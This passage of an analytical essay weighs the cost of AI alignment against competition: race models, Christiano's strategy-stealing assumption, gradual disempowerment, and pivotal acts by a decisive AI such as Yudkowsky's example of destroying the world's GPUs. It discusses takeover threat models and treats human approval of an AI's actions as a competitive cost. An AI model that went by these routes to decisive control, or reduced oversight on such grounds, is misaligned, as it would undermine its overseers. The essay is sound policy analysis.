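This works only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's. Otherwise, Leike warns, the taxes compound from generation to generation. If the tax rose tenfold each time, alignment work that cost 11% of one model's development would cost 101% of the next model's, doubling the company's costs, and 1,001% of the one after that.

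The taxes can't compound if researchers find a single method that works at every level of capability. If the search costs X, including the tax, and humanity could raise Y in time, Y only has to be greater than X. The tax makes little difference to the outcome unless the cost before tax was already close to Y. Leike's tenfold or even hundredfold figure is based on this reasoning.

A delay is harder to make up. If alignment research can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, developers have to slow down or pause, which Leike calls a very difficult coordination problem. So Leike recommends starting automated alignment research as early as possible and keeping its development and time-to-deployment taxes low.

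The argument seems right for a company with plenty of chips and weaker for one without. A tax of 1,000% means the same research takes eleven times as much compute. If the company can't spare that compute, the research takes eleven times as long, so the performance tax becomes a delay. The research AI has no market competitors, but it uses chips that the company also needs for its products and for training its next model. A Plan D team with a fixed allowance of compute would face the full slowdown.

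The AI that the research produces faces different competitive pressures from the AI that does the research. If the alignment method puts developers at little disadvantage, the leader can give it to competitors and expect them to use it. If the disadvantage stays large, the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that competitors who are racing hard will refuse the method, and that their AI will probably go rogue. The leader would then have to stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. A company could also stop, let others overtake it and pass its safety research to whoever is in front, but few chief executives would agree to that.

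### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the relation between leads and safety mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

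Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead over the second team. Take a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, so that the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It would then have slightly less than a 30% chance of success, worth a little under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth exactly 0.3. It therefore has no reason to cut corners. If the enmity were 1, the leader could afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be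 70% instead of 40%.

So in this model, a leader whose rivals fear a disaster more than they fear losing has a larger margin for precautions than its lead alone would give it.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. When µ = 1, a team could gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. For that case, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

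| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only low-capability teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams.

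Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team then can't tell when it is weak or when a rival is close behind, and those are the situations in which it gains most from taking risks.

The model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, so a reckless team does no harm unless it wins. It also assumes that each team chooses its precautions only once, so a team can't slow down in response to seeing a rival do so. Later models show that the result about information depends heavily on this second assumption.

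### When a small lead makes things worse

A lead doesn't always help. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. A, B, α and β describe how productive that compute is. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so even a developer that is behind has some chance.

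Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%, for example from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to 2.8 to 1 (74%). If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, more expensive compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which equals 1 here, because only then does higher spending by everyone make a disaster more likely.

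They also ask what happens when one developer gets cheaper compute than the others. A large enough discount can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller discount may do harm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, explains that developers who are only slightly behind may find it worthwhile to catch up by trading safety for performance.

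This is a serious problem for a Plan C company. A two-month lead gives it a little time for safety but encourages everybody behind it to take more risks. Helping the most safety-conscious developer can also make a less careful competitor cut corners. Such help reliably improves safety only when the competitor thinks safety is far easier than it is and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

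Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values rather than proving them mathematically. The benefit of a very large discount also depends on the assumption that developers want to win and don't value performance for its own sake. A company that earns more from every improvement might keep improving performance after its rivals had given up.

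### Whether the leader will slow down

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced each other for at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

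Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they fell behind, and less likely when they were ahead. These findings come from an exploratory analysis run after the two preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer endangers everyone. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a lead makes people more careful.

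Companies can watch each other and respond, which the 2013 model leaves out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. So although Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how capable a rival is may encourage risk-taking, knowing that it has stopped can make stopping worthwhile. At intermediate levels of trust, however, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can backfire, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

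The same economists examine leads directly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can develop their technology at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. The danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety research. In one example, a firm with a small lead considers moving only as fast as safety allows until its rival catches up. If both firms would then continue at the safe speed, slowing down is the better choice. If the rival would go on racing, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit and racing earns it 0.3448, so it races from the start. The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, since the lead and the danger are the same in both cases.

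Cooperation is harder still when firms hide what they have built. The longer a firm keeps an AI system secret, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to abandon the safe speed. However, the model is a poor guide to Dai's story because safety research in it advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a leader can't use its lead to speed up that research.

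*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much a single careful company can achieve. The model starts with three companies whose AI can automate machine learning engineering. In the main scenario, their race produces AI that surpasses human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute each company may put into research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

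More compute for safety doesn't make up for the lost time in this scenario. If all three companies keep racing but have to devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. This is partly because Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. The 75% is also an assumption, taken from the AI Futures Project. If AI can do safety research as well as Leike hopes, extra compute should reduce the risk more than it does here.

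### The example system in a race

Inside a leading company, the example system could work as a research assistant. In that role, needing twice the compute is a small burden by Leike's standards. A Plan D team with a fixed allowance of chips would get half as much research out of it, a significant loss but not enough to make the plan fail.

Whether the three-month delay is fatal depends on the developer's lead. A nine-month lead would shrink to six months, but with a two-month lead, the unaligned rival would arrive a month earlier.

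Human approval is a more lasting handicap. Much alignment research consists of reading, reasoning and writing, which can proceed without approval, but every important experiment has to wait for a person to approve it. A hundred reviewers could review 9,600 requests in an eight-hour day. That is plenty if each experiment occupies many chips for hours, but far too few if the system learns by running thousands of quick tests every minute.

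Unlike the three-month delay, the slower pace keeps reducing the company's lead. If approvals slow its research to 80% of the rival's speed, the remaining six-month lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and is gone after two and a half years. At half the rival's speed, the lead lasts a year. Before it runs out, the company has to produce a successor that people can trust to run experiments unsupervised, or find some other way to keep the rival from overtaking it.

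## When aligned systems compete indefinitely with others

If a leading company loses its lead and no agreement restrains its rivals, its aligned AI has to compete with theirs for as long as they exist. In the contender story, this competition continues indefinitely because companies, governments and private citizens all run capable AI, some of it unaligned, and no system becomes strong enough to end it.

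Wei Dai's Corrigible Contender is attractive because it requires little political cooperation. Things could go well without a worldwide agreement or anyone being far ahead, if everyone could get an aligned AI as good as the unaligned ones. It is also the only one of Dai's five stories that doesn't depend on restricting access to the AI. But Dai says that this AI can't give up any capability for safety.

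One reason is that slower competitors get less of the resources nobody owns yet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano points out that most resources are still unclaimed. A country ten years ahead in technology would expand into space first and, in the very long run, claim more of it. If property were completely secure, cautious people could live on what they had and develop AI as slowly as they liked, but they would still get a smaller share of the unclaimed resources.

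### Why Christiano aims for about 10%

Christiano's ideal is an aligned AI as efficient and capable as the best AI that people could build by any means. In iterated amplification, copies of an AI help people train its successor. His stated goal for this method was an overhead of about 10% in cost and performance, though he said this might not be possible.

He has two reasons for being so strict. One is that researchers find it hard to judge how much a safety method will reduce a system's competitiveness. A method that forbids some training technique clearly gives something up, but nobody can say in advance whether that technique will make a difference of 2% or a factor of ten. Researchers who accept a method because the disadvantage seems small enough can easily be too optimistic.

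The other reason is political. Developers need an agreement to use alignment methods that make AI much less efficient, because a developer who adopts one alone falls behind. Without an agreement, the most efficient AI comes from whoever accepts the greatest risk. Christiano expects society to give up some efficiency for alignment, but a larger loss makes agreement harder.

Christiano would also like alignment to take up a shrinking share of resources as AI becomes more powerful. For example, a fixed alignment cost of $10 million a year adds 10% to the cost of a system that otherwise costs $100 million a year, but only 1% if the system costs $1 billion a year. He has argued that some aligned designs might have a fixed cost like this.

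### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption (2019), for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources can find a corresponding strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. Christiano was answering the worry that aligned AI might be at a disadvantage even with equally good technology, because an unaligned AI can pursue a single goal while people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

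The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Applied to AI, the idea is that if an unaligned system gets rich by running a business, an aligned system can run the same kind of business and give its owner the profits.

Christiano then uses an argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If the people divide into 99 equal groups and each group does as well as the AI, together they should end up with 99% of the influence.

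Competing indefinitely works only if people can build aligned AI about as capable as its rival. They also need to be in the majority, because an unaligned AI may gain by working with others who share its values, and people can copy that only if their own values are at least as common. Finally, the rival's strategy has to be one that anyone could use, such as gathering resources, rather than one like exploiting parliamentary rules that favour its particular values.

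Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail.

| Exception | Why people may be unable to copy the rival | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Failed alignment | They can build capable AI, but not AI that serves them | The most important exception |
| Value drift | Later generations may want different things | Much less worrying than other changes in values |
| Institutions | Organisations that pursue short-term measures of success may be the most effective | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
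| Fragility | A rival can threaten people with a plague that doesn't harm machines | People could protect themselves by extreme means, but almost certainly won't have to |
| Manipulation | A rival can redirect an aligned AI by changing what its user wants | Isolation would help, but people may not accept it |
| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideologies may spread more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
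| Threats | A small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | Uncertain, but possibly serious |
| Recklessness | A rival may use productive methods that risk extinction | Probably minor |
| Unity | AIs with explicit goals may cooperate more easily than people | Probably minor |
| Simulations | Civilisations may also have influence through simulations of them | Strange, but no obvious reason for the assumption to fail |
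| Other wants | People also spend resources on things besides future influence | Probably small, though he isn't confident |

The last exception can still make a large difference. If the unaligned AI has 1% of resources and devotes all of them to future influence, while people devote a tenth of theirs, the AI gets about 9% of the influence.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He notes that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. Rohin Shah accepts that people with aligned AI and 99% of the resources would probably keep their share if they didn't fight among themselves, but wonders how they would get into that position. If nobody solves alignment and companies deploy AI anyway, unaligned systems will probably get most of the resources.

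Dai also objected that a corrigible AI respects its user's short-term preferences, including mistaken ones, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant what a user would want on reflection, such as for the AI to gather resources and keep the user in control of them. An aligned AI could then follow plans that its user could never have devised. Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow requests in mind when he argued that the AI would be safe, and much broader ones when he argued that it would be competitive.

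The more an AI relies on its own view of what people would want, the better it can compete, but the more harm it can do if that view is wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they give up many of the things their AI could do.

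### Cheap AI and clever AI

The qualities that indefinite competition rewards depend on the scenario. In Kokotajlo's "Gradual Economic Takeover" scenario, economic growth speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to do most of the work, but nobody holds most of the power. The most popular and successful designs determine which values shape the future, so an aligned system has to offer a good combination of price and performance. Being first matters little, because a better design has decades to replace an earlier one.

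In Final Conflict, the economy is similar, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade fighting for control of the future through propaganda, alliances and other means short of open war. The most far-sighted faction can defeat a richer one, so every faction wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares little about their cost.

In Kokotajlo's illustrations, doubling an AI's intelligence is worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in Gradual Economic Takeover, and to a hundredth in Final Conflict. If the same relations hold for small differences, an aligned AI that is 10% less intelligent than its rival has to be 19% cheaper to compete in the first scenario and about half the price in the second.

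The same safety method can therefore succeed in one scenario and fail in the other. Impact regularisation, for example, makes an AI avoid having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo thinks such an AI could compete in the ordinary economy but would be a poor adviser to a world leader, who needs advice that has large effects.

Kokotajlo also worries that competitors may gain an advantage by giving up things that people value. In the worst case, an economy full of competing AIs would lose everything that didn't help it produce more, including art, philosophy and leisure. An aligned AI that protected these things would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Even a perfect alignment method wouldn't solve this, because the disadvantage would come from protecting what the AI's users wanted.

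Kokotajlo admits that the advantage may be small, in which case it would matter only under very intense competition on price and performance. But such competition is most likely when there is plenty of time, because many designs get a chance and luck matters less. Since aligning AI also takes time, Kokotajlo hopes for a moderate race in which being early matters, but not so much that nobody can take the time to be careful.

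### Falling behind once and falling behind every year

An overhead can reduce aligned systems' resources or their growth rate. Suppose aligned systems start with 90% of the world's resources and unaligned systems have the rest. If the aligned systems lose a tenth of their resources once and then grow as fast as their rivals, their share falls to 89% and stays there.

If they grow more slowly, their share keeps falling:

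share of aligned systems = 9 / (9 + e^(gt))

Here t is the time in years and g is the difference between the two continuously compounded annual growth rates, expressed as a decimal (one percentage point is 0.01). The share reaches half when e^(gt) equals 9, which takes ln 9 / g, or about 2.2 / g, years.

| Growth disadvantage | Years until a 90% share falls to half | Years until a 99% share falls to half |
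|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a year | 220 | 460 |
| 5 percentage points a year | 44 | 92 |
| 10 percentage points a year | 22 | 46 |

Christiano's 10% could fall into either category. If an aligned system costs 10% more to set up but then grows normally, the extra cost hardly matters. But if all systems reinvest their output and the overhead reduces aligned systems' growth by a tenth, it is much more dangerous when growth is fast. In an economy that grows 3% a year, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, and aligned systems' share would take more than 700 years to fall from 90% to 50%. In an economy that doubles every year, as in the later years of the *AI 2040* scenario, the difference is about seven percentage points, and the same fall takes 32 years.

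So it matters whether the overhead shrinks over time. If aligned systems grow ten points more slowly at first but halve the difference every decade, their share levels off at about 68%. An alignment method with a large initial overhead could therefore be tolerable in the contender story if researchers keep reducing that overhead.

### Gradual disempowerment

In these calculations, people benefit from whatever aligned systems own. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if each AI does what its user asks.

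They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they mostly earn by working. Governments have similar reasons to educate their citizens and give them political rights, since they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can more easily ignore what their citizens want.

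If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes people out of it. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that lets AI make investments and choose suppliers, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may likewise fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

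Christiano thought in 2019 that institutions were much weaker than people in the relevant sense and would probably stay so over the medium term. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this might not last: institutions could become far more independent once they no longer need human workers. Their argument seems the stronger one in a story with no end date, so competitive aligned AI is necessary in the contender story but may not be enough. Their suggested remedies include AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition. These delegates would be much like Dai's contenders, but Kulveit and colleagues also want new democratic processes and other institutional reforms.

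### A large initial share

People own nearly everything today, so they would begin with a large majority of the world's resources. This gives them time, but less than the size of their share might suggest. Starting with 99% instead of 90% increases their initial advantage elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1, but only about doubles the time until their share falls to half.

Kulveit and colleagues mention a historical precedent from the writer Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Aristocrats kept much of their land, but other sources of wealth grew faster.

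A majority can also change the rules, for example by taxing those who save the most or banning dangerous systems. People would have generations to notice the problem and act if the disadvantage were one point a year, but only about two decades if it were ten. In the ten-point case, those gaining from unaligned AI would also have more money each year to spend on opposing new rules. A large initial share therefore helps most if people use it early to pass laws.

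### Laws that bind every competitor

As in a slowdown, a law could impose the same alignment tax on every competitor, for example by requiring people to review important AI decisions. This would require the coordination that the contender story was meant to avoid, although countries might coordinate more easily on rules for particular uses of AI than on a general slowdown.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies stand to gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt it, people may end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. Other remedies can have side effects. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who no longer earn wages, those citizens can keep their living standards. But the government then has less need of their work and taxes, and more power over their income.

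A cheaper rule might cover only the most dangerous work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for tasks that could cause a catastrophe, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. If all tasks initially cost the same and 1% of them become ten times as expensive, total costs rise by 9%, just within Christiano's target. If that 1% become a hundred times as expensive, total costs nearly double.

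Someone still has to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand. This may be possible for work on viruses or weapons, and would make a costly safety method practical in the contender story. But it would do little about gradual disempowerment, which results from many ordinary decisions about hiring, investment and government services.

### Slow adoption

Competition may also be less fierce than these arguments assume. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. For example, if an unaligned AI finds a promising drug three months before an aligned AI finds one, the lead matters less because both drugs then spend years in clinical trials. According to *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), an earlier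 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention in safety-critical fields.

Slow adoption makes a larger tax tolerable as long as everyone adopts AI slowly. But human review slows companies down, so competition gives them a reason to remove it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to make drug testing faster and more efficient. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so slow adoption wouldn't remove the unaligned rivals.

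They would therefore treat alignment as only one of a range of defences, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. If hospitals, banks and power companies can withstand attacks by unaligned AI, aligned systems don't have to outperform every such AI to keep people safe. Resilience does less to help an aligned company that is slowly losing its customers.

Public opposition could also change the outcome. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause a sudden social upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues do explain that resistance might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion,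 but Jedlička is right that failure isn't certain.

However, opposition wouldn't necessarily make things easier for aligned AI. It might lead to laws that bind everyone, or to a major conflict in which each side wants the most capable AI it can get, as in Final Conflict.

### The example system in permanent competition

The example system needs twice its rival's compute. If compute is nearly the whole cost of running it, its overhead is about 100%, ten times Christiano's target. In a business that spends a tenth of its budget on compute and the rest on buildings, materials and staff, doubling the compute raises total costs by 10%. The system might compete there for a while, but compute will probably make up more of a company's costs as AI does more of the company's work.

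The effect on growth could be worse. If the overhead limits companies using the example system to 10% growth a year while their rivals grow by 20%, those companies' market share would fall from 90% to 50% in roughly 25 years.

The three-month delay matters much less. If resources double every year, a three-month head start gives the rival about 19% more than it would otherwise have. The aligned share falls from 90% to about 88% and stays there, even if every later version is also three months late. The share would keep falling only if the delays became longer.

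Human approval is the greatest problem because the number of reviewers has to grow with the business. A company that starts with 100 reviewers and doubles its activity every year would need more than 100,000 after ten years, if the system kept asking for approval of the same share of its actions. If the company required approval for only the most dangerous 1% of actions, a reviewer who handles 96 requests a day could cover 9,600 actions, but the number of reviewers would still have to double every year.

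In a contest like Final Conflict, the system would do better as an adviser to a government. The government could afford twice the compute, and ministers would make the final decisions anyway. The government would be at a disadvantage only when its ministers couldn't understand the best plan and a rival government was willing to trust its AI and act.

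## When one system gains decisive control

If one AI system became strong enough to stop every rival from catching up, competition would end, so aligned AI would have to win only once. The winning system would have a decisive strategic advantage, which the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.

People who favour this story usually doubt that any milder approach would last. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that two years after the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. He expects weaker and weaker groups to follow as chips spread and algorithms improve, so even if the leader behaves responsibly, someone else eventually won't. Yudkowsky concludes that one of the first developers has to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents the others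 from building a dangerous one.

### Reaching the threshold first

In Wei Dai's table, a sovereign and a pivotal tool both need a high capability advantage, yet in both cases developers can sacrifice some capability for safety. These are compatible because the advantage is over rivals' systems at the decisive moment, while the loss is relative to the unaligned system the same developer could have built.

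Suppose decisive control takes a capability of 100 on some scale, the best rival has reached 60, and the leader could build an unaligned system that scores 150. The leader can give up a third of that capability for safety and still gain decisive control. If it gives up half, its AI scores 75, which makes it more capable than any rival's but not capable enough to stop them.

The story works if an aligned system reaches the capability needed for decisive control before any rival does. Performance beyond that threshold is unnecessary. The developer also needs time to use what it has built, so there are two conditions:

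C ≥ C*

d + u < L

Here C is the aligned system's capability and C* is the threshold. L is the lead the developer would have over its nearest rival in reaching the threshold if it ignored alignment, d is the delay that alignment adds, and u is the time the system needs to take control. With a nine-month lead, a six-month delay leaves three months, which is enough for a decisive act that takes one month but not for one that takes four.

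Cost matters only if it adds to the delay. Kokotajlo expects that the first project able to build such an AI could probably attract plenty of investment before using the AI, perhaps because a government took the project over.

Lost performance also matters mainly as lost time. If an aligned design is always 30% less capable than an unaligned one, and both double in capability every year, the aligned design reaches any given level about six months later. If both double every week, the delay is less than four days. Rapid progress therefore shortens the delay from lost performance, but it makes careful checking harder. If an AI improves itself in ten rounds and people spend a week checking each one, the checks add ten weeks, and an unchecked rival might finish all ten rounds in that time.

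In Kokotajlo's FOOM scenario, an extreme case, one system or one laboratory's family of systems reaches a level of performance at which it starts to improve very rapidly and become much cheaper, until whoever benefits from it has a decisive advantage. A second project's system might be twice as capable and half the price but take 100 days longer to build. It would be the better product in an ordinary market, but in FOOM it loses because it arrives too late.

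Kokotajlo later wondered whether the key date is when someone can build a system or when someone actually does. If there are only a few major projects, all fairly responsible, they might choose not to build the quicker design. A safer design could then win even though it takes longer to build.

### Building a sovereign or a tool

The two conditions apply equally to a sovereign and a tool, but the sovereign will probably take longer to align. It acts on its own view of what is good, so its developers have to get its values right before they let it take over. In one version, it would follow people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky considers this out of reach for a first attempt because human values are too complicated to teach an AI without a chance to correct mistakes. Kokotajlo also expects that training AI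 to have human values, known as value learning, will take longer than other approaches, which is a serious weakness when 100 days can decide the contest.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, suggests that choosing a tool might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A tool can ask its users what they mean, before and during a task. Its tasks are limited, so its builders may be able to restrict its abilities to what each task requires. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients would be hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value.

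But asking people takes time. In a discussion on the same page, Paul Christiano argued that an AI that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision is at a great disadvantage. The people may need advice from other AIs, which also need decisions from people. Christiano preferred an AI that asks occasionally and otherwise follows the instruction it predicts a person would give. He argued that this AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if an AI that always asked would have failed too.

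Yudkowsky thought it might be much easier to build an AI that avoids unnecessary side effects and tells its users about any large ones it expects. This AI wouldn't need to predict what people would think of everything it did.

The disadvantage Christiano describes is smaller for a tool that performs one decisive act than for a contender. A developer can accept the delay of a few hundred human decisions if the contest then ends, but a contender would keep needing such decisions while its rivals avoided the delay.

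### Relying on the tool's users

The people in charge of a powerful AI may be tempted to use it for ends that everyone else would consider bad, such as making themselves emperors. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* calls this moral hazard. People face this temptation mainly during development if the AI is a sovereign, but for as long as they give it orders if it is a tool. This is one reason Arbital sees a case for building a sovereign eventually, even if it would be too dangerous to build first.

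Appointing overseers may only pass the temptation on to them. Arbital suggests that both the programmers and the overseers should have to approve each task. This rule would fail if the overseers could redevelop the technology within a month in a form that obeyed only them. When there are only a few tasks, requiring both approvals should cause little delay, so the safeguard seems practical.

The temptation may also arise before anyone reaches the threshold. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people could use AI of intermediate capability to take lasting control of a country or an AI company. They expect this risk to arise before the risk of AI itself taking over, because a takeover is easier when AI is helping people who already have some power. A later superintelligence might not restore the balance of power, since the same people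 would control it.

Well-meaning users can make mistakes too. Dai worries that AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or persuade them with mistaken moral arguments. In a discussion of Dai's success stories, one participant imagined careful developers ordering their AI to let them shut down unsafe projects with as little disruption as possible. Another replied that choosing careful developers makes a disaster less likely, but the story still relies on their judgement.

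### Why a weak AI may not be enough

Limiting a tool's abilities makes it safer, but Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued that an AI weak enough to be easily made safe is too weak to end the danger. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it requires only slightly more power than the least drastic act that would work. The AI would have to find all the chips, probably with microscopic machines, and a system that could do this could also kill everyone if its aims were wrong.

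The argument is that rival developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the leader. If people could stop these rivals without advanced AI, they could do it now. If they can't, the AI has to find a plan that people couldn't devise themselves, and they won't be able to foresee all its effects. The AI can't practise on the real task, because the rivals would notice the first failed attempt to destroy their chips. Its alignment therefore has to hold in conditions more dangerous than any its developers could safely test.

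If Yudkowsky is right, the AI in this story must reach a minimum level of capability, and extra safety can't make up for falling short. A pivotal tool that is slightly too weak leaves rivals free to continue, whereas a contender that is slightly weaker than its rivals just gets a slightly smaller share of the world's resources.

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks meeting that standard is nearly all of the difficulty, and that developers could then reduce the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. But he doesn't expect present methods to meet even the 50% standard, and MIRI now prefers an international halt.

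Some proposed acts are less violent. An AI might invent a way to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the scans as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each simulated researcher would have more than 800 years to work on alignment. But an AI able to invent this technology might be very dangerous, and other dangerous systems might arrive first.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano doubts that such plans are impossible to check, because in almost every field checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also expects developers to train AI on smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine the resulting skills in large projects. These points weaken the case for a floor, since people might safely use plans they couldn't have devised. They are less reassuring for a single act that affects the whole world, because one serious mistake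 in checking could be fatal.

### Gradual progress and a moving threshold

Christiano also rejects the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at this gradually. By the time one system could overpower humanity with microscopic machines, he thinks slightly less capable ones would already have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways.

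Aligned AI could then reduce the danger gradually, so even an AI too weak for a pivotal act would be useful. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

Gradual progress alone doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because AI also has to become useful enough to protect people before it becomes dangerous enough to kill them.

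*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that decisive control may depend on the capability gap between developers rather than on a fixed level of capability. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one only slightly behind. If several developers are roughly equal, none can take control, however little they spend on alignment.

The threshold then moves as rivals improve. Suppose a system needs a 15-level lead over its best rival to gain control, and that rival is at level 15. A leader that could reach level 35 needs only level 30, so it can give up five levels for safety. If the rival reaches level 20, the leader needs level 35 and can't give up any. Dai's "Yes" to a trade-off therefore makes most sense if the threshold is fixed or the leader is very far ahead.

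### The politics of a decisive act

Rivals may act against the leader before it gains decisive control. Christiano argues that a company powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks seeking the same restrictions through ordinary politics is more realistic, though success would be historically unusual.

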